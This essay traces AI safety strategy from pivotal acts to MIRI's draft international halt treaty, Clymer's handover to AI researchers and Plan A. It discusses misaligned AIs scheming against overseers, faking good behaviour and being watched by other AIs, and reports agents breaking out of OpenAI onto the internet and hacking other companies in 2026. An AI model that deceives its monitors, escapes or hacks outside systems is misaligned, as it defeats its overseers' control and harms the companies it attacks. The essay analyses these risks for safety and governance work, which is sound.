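### Karnofsky: the careful contain the careless

In *Racing through a minefield*, published on 22 December 2022, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that a coalition do the job. He compared AI companies and governments to racers crossing a minefield in which any mine could endanger everyone. A careful racer who goes too fast may set off a mine, and one who goes too slowly leaves others to set one off. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-racking even if making an AI safe took only 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip it.

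Karnofsky hoped that the careful companies and governments would together always be strong enough to contain the careless ones. They could share safety methods while keeping their most dangerous knowledge secret, and make deals or even merge to avoid racing one another. Once they had safe AI, they could use it to find and fix security holes, speed up alignment research, and compete with dangerous AIs for money and allies. He knew that people often discussed this problem in terms of pivotal acts, but he disliked that framing.

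The mandate in this plan would grow in stages. Companies would promise not to deploy AI that failed certain safety tests, and new companies would feel pressure to make the same promise. Governments would later turn these promises into enforceable regulations and treaties. In an emergency, they might stop a dangerous project with sanctions, cyberattacks or military force, as they sometimes try to do with nuclear weapons programmes.

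In a longer version of the argument, Karnofsky imagined a leading company called Magma, which has between six months and two years before anyone else could deploy comparable AI, and a monitoring body called IAIA, which might be a private nonprofit or an agency set up by treaty. The IAIA would rely mainly on its expertise, which governments would normally respect enough to follow its advice. If necessary, it would ask them to suppress dangerous AI by force. Karnofsky wanted the plan to leave the same governments in charge of the same people.

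He also allowed for a last resort close to a pivotal act. If other developers were about to release dangerous systems, Magma and the IAIA might deploy an AI that itself had a real chance of causing a catastrophe. He wanted a high bar for this because developers would be biased towards thinking their own systems were safer. The same bias affects the rest of the plan, since someone has to decide who counts as careful, and he didn't settle who should decide.

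Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he rejected the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If some companies don't want to slow down, a deal among those that do won't be enough.

### Grace: many people slowing down

On the same day as Karnofsky, Grace argued for slowing AI down before anyone had built dangerous systems. No one has to lead this effort. Researchers can decline to do the work, funders can spend their money elsewhere, chip makers can choose their customers, and legislators can pass laws in their own countries. Each already has the authority to do this, so no one needs a mandate to act for humanity.

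Grace thought people dismissed the idea because they imagined either terrorism or a miraculous global agreement. She argued that people coordinate all the time without treaties. Hardly anybody eats sand, because nobody benefits from it, or goes out in Victorian clothes, because it would seem strange. Societies also hold back valuable technologies out of caution or for ethical reasons. Few countries have seriously pursued human cloning, for example, although no central authority forces them all to abstain.

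She also used simple games to question whether countries or companies are really in an arms race. Two players each have 10 units of wealth, and building a weapon costs 1. If only one of them builds, the builder takes everything the other has, so building is always the better choice. Grace then changed the game so that building a weapon might also destroy everything both players had. If the chance of this is 50%, each player should do whatever the other does.

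The same rules give the payoffs for any chance *p*. If the other player doesn't build, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and not building is worth 0. If the other player does build, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and not building is worth −10.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the other player builds | Best choice if the other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
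| 45% to 90% | Build | Don't build |
| Above 90% | Don't build | Don't build |

Grace stressed that her numbers were made up. The median machine-learning researcher in her surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, which is low enough to make building the best choice in this game. But the result depends heavily on the loss assigned to extinction. If each player loses 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of extinction reaches about 8%.

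In a more detailed model, Grace let each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one case, an unsafe AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent was racing as fast as it could, yet the other player still did best by putting all its effort into safety. This was because half of its safety work also helped the opponent, and that help was worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AGI. Grace concluded only that it is far from obvious when people should race.

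Yudkowsky had argued that anything short of a complete worldwide halt would only delay the catastrophe. Grace suspected that people who argue this way treat a short delay as no delay. She argued that one extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, so the delay matters even if people use only a tiny fraction of them well. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020, and people might agree to another year's delay after the first. She didn't think regulators needed to understand AI deeply to slow it down, because it is easier to obstruct something than to make it work well.

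A delay still isn't enough to end the acute risk period unless people use it to reach something lasting. Grace only tentatively favoured trying to slow AI in the near term, and mainly wanted people to stop rejecting the idea without thinking about it. She also pointed out that Americans who expected China to race ahead had overlooked that China could propose a mutual slowdown. If fear of China was all that kept the United States from slowing down, the United States would agree.

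## MIRI's turn from building aligned AI to seeking an international halt, 2018–2026

While Critch, Karnofsky and Grace were proposing alternatives to a pivotal act, MIRI was losing hope in its own plan. That plan, as of 2017, required developers to understand how their AI systems solved problems, and MIRI's research was supposed to help them. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that the research wasn't working. Over the next five years, it moved from technical work to campaigning, and eventually drafted a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky had classed as impossible in 2006.

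### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI had begun new lines of research that mixed theory with software engineering, and that it would keep most of the results private, publishing one only after a deliberate decision to do so. He called the aim "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI kept the work private partly because ideas for building an AI that people can understand might also help a careless project build AI sooner. This suited the 2017 plan, which required the leading project to be able to keep its research unpublished.

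Two years later, MIRI told its supporters that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as the institute's main work. Since MIRI had published so little, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or just too hard for a small team. The failure helps explain why Yudkowsky sounded grim in the 2021 conversations.

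The LessWrong user robo (2024) thought the whole approach had been a mistake. In *robo's Shortform*, robo wrote that from 2013 to 2023, people who feared AI had tried to stop others from building dangerous AIs by researching how to build AIs, and had thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. These people weren't ready when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation. MIRI had reasons for expecting a ban to fail, which the 2021 logs cover at length, but it hadn't worked out in any detail what a ban would look like. Robo thought the community still had no plan for a day when 40% of people shared its fears.

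### Dignity, measured in bits

On 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, and suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, even if survival stayed very unlikely. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's later book, opens with this post.

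His unit was the bit, meaning one doubling of the odds. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is worth one bit, and so is raising them from 1:1 (a 50% chance) to 2:1 (about 67%). His test for pivotal acts had been different. He hadn't counted the card that raised the share of good outcomes from 50% to 51% as pivotal, but on the 2022 scale it is worth about 0.06 bits, and seventeen such cards in a row are worth about one bit. Someone who accepts the new scale has a reason to work on things that will probably fail, such as a treaty, and on things that help only a little.

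Yudkowsky remained pessimistic about politics. He still expected Facebook AI Research to destroy the world if the more careful companies held back, though he thought humanity would at least die knowing what was happening. He also warned against desperate schemes, arguing that people facing terrible odds tend to assume something convenient and unlikely so that they can make a plan, and that after a few such assumptions their plans no longer fit the real world.

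### The *Time* article

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking companies to pause training of any AI more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine, he called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

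Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should be willing to destroy it with an air strike, and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. He explained that he meant conventional strikes, which members would have to be willing to carry out even if the other country had nuclear weapons.

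In 2021, Yudkowsky treated the risk of nuclear war as a reason to give up on governments. By 2023 he was asking governments to impose a ban, though his estimate of what one would take had hardly changed.

Others changed their minds too. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wrote that people in AI safety had thought a global pause unlikely until about 2023, and that they were right to put more effort into getting one after ChatGPT made the public pay attention. In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI's first priority was now to make it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Explaining the danger to the public came second and alignment research third, because MIRI thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time.

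### Giving up on a single project

In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world might handle superintelligence. Governments might leave companies mostly alone. Rival countries might hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. The United States might race to build superintelligence in a national project and then use it to control what everybody else did. Or countries might build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and use it to impose a halt. Barnett and Scher thought the other three courses carried unacceptable risks, and recommended the off switch.

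The national project is the closest of the four to MIRI's 2017 plan, with a state in place of the well-run company. The off switch resembles the emergency tools for disabling AI hardware that Critch recommended in 2022 and Yudkowsky then called obviously impossible.

In September 2025, MIRI also rejected what would seem the safest version of a single project, in which governments would combine all frontier AI development under tight international controls and ban everything else. It argued that by far the most likely outcome would still be that everyone dies. Unlike the careful project in the 2017 plan, this one would have no competitors and could take its time, so MIRI must now think that not knowing how to align AI is a bigger obstacle than haste.

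Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same month. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's will cause human extinction. Bensinger and colleagues make nearly the same argument in MIRI's online introduction, and add that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and banning research into more efficient AI algorithms. During its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before.

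### What the draft agreement would do

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues turned these proposals into a draft treaty, with a commentary on each article. They accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign it, but they wanted something ready for negotiators to use if world leaders became alarmed, which robo had complained was missing.

They begin by arguing that a partial pause would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the two countries would have to lead a coalition that stopped AI development everywhere, including in countries that hadn't joined.

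A council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could make new decisions only if its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body that handled inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore propose limiting the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

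| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that already existed | Banned |

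In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the upper limit, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People had already downloaded many of these models, and governments can't get the copies back. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving those copies very much.

Inspectors would also have to watch the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and anyone cheating with a legal cluster would have to run it nonstop for about two years.

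That protection weakens quickly if algorithms keep improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and somebody could then train it in a week on an unmonitored cluster. A training run that needs 10,000 chips would need about five after seven years at this rate, compared with about 230 at the slower rate that Ngo cited in 2021.

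For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that research bans are normally a bad idea. They think this one is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work, and inspectors could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A ban would also guard against sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

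### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but their owners would have to tell the technical body two weeks before moving any chips.

Intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The agreement's limit is 16 chips, so enforcing it on small clusters would depend on sales records, informers and police work. New chips should be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and depends on the ASML machines that Shulman mentioned in 2021.

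Inspectors would also need to know what people were doing with the declared chips. With the methods of 2025, training an AI needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so a data centre with slow connections could run a chatbot but couldn't easily train its successor. If inspectors couldn't tell whether the chips were training an AI or running one, the operator would have to switch them off.

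This arrangement assumes that existing AIs are fairly harmless to run. Scher and colleagues thought so in August 2025, when it wasn't clear that AIs could do research that would advance superintelligence much. They warned that if governments waited until AIs could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be much more intrusive. AI agents now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a government that signed the draft today would probably need stricter inspections than the draft describes.

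### Enforcement

Countries that stayed outside the agreement couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. A member's chips would be easier to disable because their locations would be known. Any unauthorised training run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended.

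Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the great powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities. These cases show that governments will sometimes accept such terms but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, not that the terms would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. If MIRI is right about what superintelligence would do, an agreement on it would have to prevent every such failure.

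They also considered having countries dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. Anyone who then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to catch up, which would give everybody else time to intervene. This is roughly the GPU example of 2021, but done by agreement. They chose monitoring instead, as a compromise that lets people keep using today's AI and that governments are more likely to accept.

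### How much of the old plan survives

| | MIRI's plan of 2017 | The draft agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stop | Every project that might build a world-destroying AI | The same |
| Who stops it | Probably one careful project with a lead | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What they use | A limited AGI, and the technology it invents | Inspections, export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, stronger measures |
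| When they can begin | After somebody has built an aligned AGI | Before anybody builds AGI |
| Who uses the time gained | People with a limited AGI to help them, in one example as uploads | Human researchers, over what may be decades |

The first row still rests on the reasoning of Yudkowsky's deck of cards, in which one bad project is enough. MIRI also still accepts his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, which leads it towards a halt. If nobody will learn in time to align an AI strong enough to stop the other projects, the only pivotal acts left are those that don't use such an AI. The halt is an attempt at such an act, and it relies on far more help from governments than Yudkowsky thought realistic in 2021.

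Scher and colleagues likewise refuse to rely on AI to do the alignment research. Early AGIs may not be good enough at it, and more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. The early ones may also be misaligned, and people would then have to get honest work out of a system that was trying to cheat them. Ngo suggested using AI for alignment research in 2021, and Yudkowsky rejected the idea on similar grounds, so MIRI's position on this hasn't changed. But it has given up hope that somebody could safely use a limited AGI for engineering.

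Without AI, people think at their normal speed, so 10,000 ordinary researchers would need a fifty-year halt to match what Yudkowsky's fifty uploads could do in one year. This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book that people should use the time to make humans more intelligent. Alexander also names human intelligence amplification, along with alignment, as work for a global pause. A person made somewhat more intelligent would still have human motives, and nobody can promise that an AGI would. But if the method is genetic, a child born in 2027 won't be doing research until the late 2040s.

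A short pause would therefore be of little use for this purpose. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early. Their conditions for ending it may include an alignment field with years of successes behind it, general agreement among experts that its methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world monitors. The single project that MIRI rejected in September 2025 could therefore go ahead at the end of the halt, once people knew how to run it.

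Governments could also face the old dilemma of a careful company with a careless rival. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to either keep to the agreement and risk the project succeeding, or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

Alexander worries that people have stopped preparing for the case where no halt happens. If none does, he thinks the safety-minded companies should pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, use the most advanced AIs they dare to for alignment work, and release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up. He calls this dangerous but can't think of much better. He thinks AI safety people were right to put more effort into a global pause after 2023, but that many now treat the backup plan as disreputable. MIRI's staff would probably disagree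 with his plan, because MIRI argues that a single project with no rivals and decades to spare would probably kill everyone at the present state of knowledge. If so, a project with six months to spare would do no better.

### Whether a halt is a pivotal act by states

If several governments can carry out a pivotal act together, as one of Critch's commenters assumed, a halt that worked would fit Arbital's definition. On this view, MIRI has kept the pivotal act and changed who performs it. In Critch's terms, the halt is only partly a process. Countries that join the agreement consent to it and enforce it within their own borders, but other states might destroy the data centres of a country that refuses. For that country, a few powerful governments would have imposed the halt by force.

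MIRI now faces the same questions about monitoring, violence and abuse of power that Yudkowsky asked about Critch's network of emitters. The draft agreement doesn't require monitoring every computer, as long as the research ban holds and small clusters stay too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky addressed violence himself in *Time*. In a later note, he argued that politics rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail, and that a writer who proposes a treaty should admit what enforcing it might involve. Scher and colleagues make force a last resort by including a process for settling disputes and letting members keep and buy chips that outsiders can't have.

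They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because a company that managed to align a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The treaty also divides power in a way that Critch would probably have liked, since the United States and China can each block the other. But because the council acts only by consensus, it can't order action against one of its own members. If either country cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and threats, much as it would without a treaty.

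The strongest point in MIRI's favour is that its plan is public. Critch feared that companies would race because they couldn't know what a rival with an AGI might do to them, whereas a government can read a treaty's limits beforehand and stay below them. It might still rush to build what it could before the treaty took effect, and a public threat to bomb data centres is also frightening. But nobody has to trust an unproven AI to carry out the plan, and if negotiations fail, the world is in about the same position as before.

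### A year after the book

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien published a retrospective with the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). It described how far AI had come in that year. Ordinary programmers now had agents that could finish software tasks lasting hours. In March, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national intelligence service. From May, agents broke out inside OpenAI and then onto the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies. The three writers complained that OpenAI only partly admitted this at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse it was.

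Soares (2026) repeated the book's thesis in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay published the day before. He added that a weaker version had become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The weaker version is enough for MIRI's purposes, since Scher and colleagues had argued that even a 10% chance should persuade governments to halt.

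Soares was still asking for the same thing in October. He told a podcast that the July break-in gave him hope, because it had shown people part of his argument without doing lasting harm, as far as anyone knew (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He wanted countries to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He compared this to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites, and said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if Canada had a real chance of building a superintelligence. When the host asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips. One actor would still be ending the race alone, but by buying the chip factories instead of melting the chips.

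## How other researchers restated the idea, 2023–2026

While MIRI turned towards treaties, other researchers kept working on the problem behind the pivotal act, which is how to get from the first dangerous AI to a time when nobody can destroy the world by building another. A few people on LessWrong tried to repair the concept. Most others moved on to plans in which AI systems take over alignment research, governments agree to slow AI development, or both.

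### A pivotal act without a ruler

Johannes Mayer's *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* (2023) defined a pivotal act as any act that takes humanity out of danger and leaves it able to flourish. Mayer used the term often, and it frustrated him when people objected that letting a powerful AI loose on the world is dangerous, because that is not what the term means. Under his definition, eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be a pivotal act if it prevented a misaligned AGI, and so would creating a global institution that regulated AI effectively.

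Mayer thought the task would still take a great deal of control over the world, because it means stopping everyone from building a misaligned AGI. He thought people who preferred regulation had overlooked that regulation needs this control too. But the control doesn't have to belong to one ruler. He imagined an article so clear and so likely to spread that everyone who read it would understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. Control would then be spread across all the readers' brains. In the comments, he added that the article would have to reach everyone who might make the mistake, now or later, and that none of them could want to build a misaligned AGI on purpose. Nobody could meet those conditions, so the example only shows that the definition doesn't require a ruler.

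One commenter suggested a grimmer candidate but stressed that trying it would be a terrible idea. In this scenario, a misaligned AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing thousands or millions of people. The backlash leads every major power to ban AI development and enforce the ban with military force. Mayer put the chance of that outcome at probably less than 10%, since governments that had watched an AI nearly take over might build their own, thinking they would be more careful. He suspected the commenter had predicted how governments would react by imagining how a sensible person would.

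Another commenter disliked the word "act" because, if takeoff lasts months or longer, people and AIs will probably reduce the danger through many separate actions. The commenter also thought the term sounded authoritarian and put off anyone involved in real politics. Mayer replied that a single name can cover any sequence of actions, just as "upload a human" covers a huge number of steps. He cared whether the whole plan would save humanity with very high probability.

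That answers the complaint about the number of actions, but it also removes the distinction Critch cared about. Mayer would count both a treaty carried out by twenty states and a company's attack on its rivals as pivotal acts, provided they worked. People in 2022 had mostly been arguing about who should get to decide.

### Time pressure from the inside

MIRI's 2017 plan included a stable period after the acute risk period, and in 2022 Soares thought that people could take their time once nobody was about to destroy the world. Thomas Cederborg disputed this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024). He accepted nearly every assumption a supporter of pivotal acts would want, then described how the people who remained might still rush.

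1. A group of people makes itself more intelligent, one generation at a time. As a precaution, it tries each new version of the method on only a quarter of its members.
2. The group builds a limited AI that uploads them all and gives them unlimited time to think. No outside project can threaten them. The AI also keeps them sane and makes sure that whatever they build next will do what they designed it to do.
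3. By majority vote, the group can launch a sovereign AI or take away some members' votes. It already has a popular design for the sovereign, and nobody has found a serious fault in it.
4. The newest generation realises that the latest version of the method has changed its values. The others could discover this at any time and take away its votes.
5. If the newest generation waits, it will probably lose all influence over the sovereign AI. If it gets the others to launch now, it can still shape the details.
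6. Its members are the most capable people there, so they may well succeed. They could even use a true argument, that the next generation might come out with alien values and hide them.
7. The group launches a design that nobody has properly examined.

Cederborg argued that people who are good at getting an AI to pursue a chosen aim won't necessarily be good at noticing what is wrong with the aim, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may not foresee what the project will do to society. As evidence, he pointed to a version of coherent extrapolated volition described on Arbital. The description had been up for years before people noticed that this version gives extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake. He thought successfully launching it would be far worse than extinction.

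The newest generation's choice depends on how bad it thinks a hidden fault could be. Suppose it values a future it helps to shape at 100 and a future it has no say in at 60, and expects that waiting would expose any fault. If a faulty design is worth 0, launching immediately is better whenever the chance of a fault is below 40%. If a faulty design could be worth −1,000, the chance must be below about 4%. Cederborg therefore wanted people to start studying possible aims for a sovereign AI now, and complained that no research project was devoted to it. This work can help even if it finds no good aim, because describing a fault makes people less likely to build it in.

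He accepted that each detail made his story less likely, and used the story only to refute the claim that nothing like it could happen. His other example is more convincing because it relies on ordinary voting. In it, a limited AI has ended the outside danger, and the public can launch a sovereign AI with a two-thirds vote. If the largest bloc has 70% support and loses one point a year, it has about three years to act before its support falls below two-thirds. A long international halt could face the same problem if one government expected to lose influence over how the halt ended.

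The post was originally called *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*. Wentworth objected that something that doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Martin Randall pointed to Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which counts as pivotal even though they might fail, and Wentworth agreed. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because a pivotal act has to be good, and launching his limited AI might have been a mistake if it could lead to something worse than extinction. He also pointed out that Critch, Alexander and Yudkowsky had all used the term in 2022 as more or less a synonym for shutting down every competing project. Another reader doubted that anybody could know in advance whether an act would be pivotal.

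People have discussed the term less since then. As of May 2026, the newest post in LessWrong's index of posts on pivotal acts was from August 2025. Its title urged people to think about the pivotal act again and offered a better version. The post received two comments, compared with 152 for the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. People still use the term, as in the April 2026 reappraisal of *AGI Ruin*, but mostly when discussing Yudkowsky's old arguments, and newer plans go by other names.

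### Handing alignment research to AI

In 2021, Ngo suggested that the first use of a powerful AI could be to speed up alignment research, and Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having the AI design nanomachines. By 2025, using AI to speed up alignment research had become a leading plan for making superintelligence safe.

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) describes intermediate goals that would make the problem easier, including a global pause, AIs that can do alignment research, more capable human researchers, and transparent AI systems. Carlsmith thought it more useful to improve humanity's chances a little at a time than to hold out for safety in every possible case. Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act had deliberately excluded such small improvements.

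Carlsmith gave most attention to the second of these goals. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he hoped for an AI that could do alignment research as well as the best people. He suggested starting with experimental work, where results are easier to check, and using that work to make the rest safer. He thought the effort could fail in many ways. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, the AIs might be scheming against them, or there might not be enough time and computing power.

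Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher who wrote that his goal was to put himself out of a job, worked out when a company should hand over its work to AI agents. He called this handover "passing the buck" and placed it at the point where AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human supervision no longer makes much difference to safety. A company might pass that point without noticing. If its agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, which is about twenty years of work for one person, the employee who presses the "approve" button can't be checking much of it.

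Clymer distinguished three ways of handing over to an AI. It could do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, build a more capable successor and hand over to that, or advise people on whether to trust it with either job. In each case, he asked whether the AI would be safer than the people it replaced, a lower standard than being safe. Human supervisors also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms.

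The AI has to be more capable than the people. Clymer thought companies could test this by, for example, leaving all the safety research of 2024 out of its training and asking it to rediscover the results. Its behaviour also has to be as good as it looks, and stay that way through a job that might take people years. No company can rehearse a job that long, so Clymer argued in steps. If the AIs aren't faking good behaviour at the start, they will try to keep behaving well, because that is part of good behaviour. They would keep testing one another as the work got harder, and correct small lapses before they grew. He compared alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push but falls out after a large one.

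A lot depends on whether the ball does roll back. If each handover carried a 5% chance of a lasting failure, the AIs would have about a 60% chance of still being trustworthy after ten handovers. At 1% each, the chance would be about 90%. Clymer said he didn't know whether alignment works like the ball in the bowl, but he argued that AIs could find out as well as people could. As a second line of defence, he suggested having differently trained AIs watch one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do harm. He pointed out that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power for years although nearly everyone hated him, because his opponents couldn't coordinate.

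In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues published *Automated alignment is harder than you think* through the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper raised a problem that would remain even if no AI were scheming. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so honest AIs could produce a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong, and a company could release a misaligned superintelligence because it believed the assessment. This is a serious objection to Clymer's hope that people will recognise good judgement by working with the AIs for a few months, because an AI can be right about everything its colleagues are able to check and still be wrong about something they can't.

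Even a successful handover wouldn't end the acute risk period. Clymer considered only the dangers from a company's own AIs, so somebody would still have to stop its careless competitors. People who favour this plan hope that governments will do that or that the AIs will find a good way to do it. The company would choose when to hand over, but it would make fewer and fewer of the decisions afterwards.

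### A rescue and a coup

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argued against treating alignment as the only thing that matters. They wrote that a century of technological progress might happen in a few years and force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. One danger they listed is human takeover, in which whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. Forethought also published a report that year on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup.

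This danger is a problem for any plan in which a well-meaning group acts alone, because preparing for a rescue is much the same as preparing for a coup. Either group needs a lead over its competitors, an AI that obeys it, staff who can keep a secret, and a way to disable its opponents before they can respond. Either will also promise to give up its power afterwards. If outsiders think that one such group in five wants to rule, this promise should not change their estimate, because a would-be dictator has every reason to make it too.

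A company can reassure others only by doing things that would hinder a would-be dictator, such as letting outsiders see which values it trains into its AIs. A company this open would have trouble carrying out a surprise attack, but it would be much better placed to take part in an agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued that people can't leave every problem for an aligned superintelligence to solve, because some problems will arise before it exists and some opportunities will disappear early. If they are right, a group that stops the immediate danger and leaves the larger questions for later, as Soares wanted, will settle some of those questions in the meantime, whether or not it means to.

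### Plans for more or less political will

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt graded plans by how much political will would be available to carry them out, so that there would be a plan even if governments and companies cared very little. Others in the field now use his letter labels for the plans as shorthand. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he is one of six people who wrote the most detailed plan for a world with plenty of political will.

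The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. The group was already well known for its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander wrote parts of the new scenario but isn't listed as a co-author. His summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains the deal that the scenario depends on. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and the other can check that it does.

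In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supporter of Plan A identified openness about research as the plan's main mechanism. Companies would keep their customers' conversations private but publish how they train their AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six writers, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would improve safety research and make it harder to abuse power. It would also let slower companies and countries catch up, so that nobody had a decisive lead. MIRI's 2017 plan had needed one careful project to keep its secrets and stay ahead.

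Alexander gave several reasons for not prolonging the slowdown. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Either country might secretly train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until somebody could train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The plan therefore lets AI advance to about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pauses there for as long as alignment takes. Billions of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other AIs watch them.

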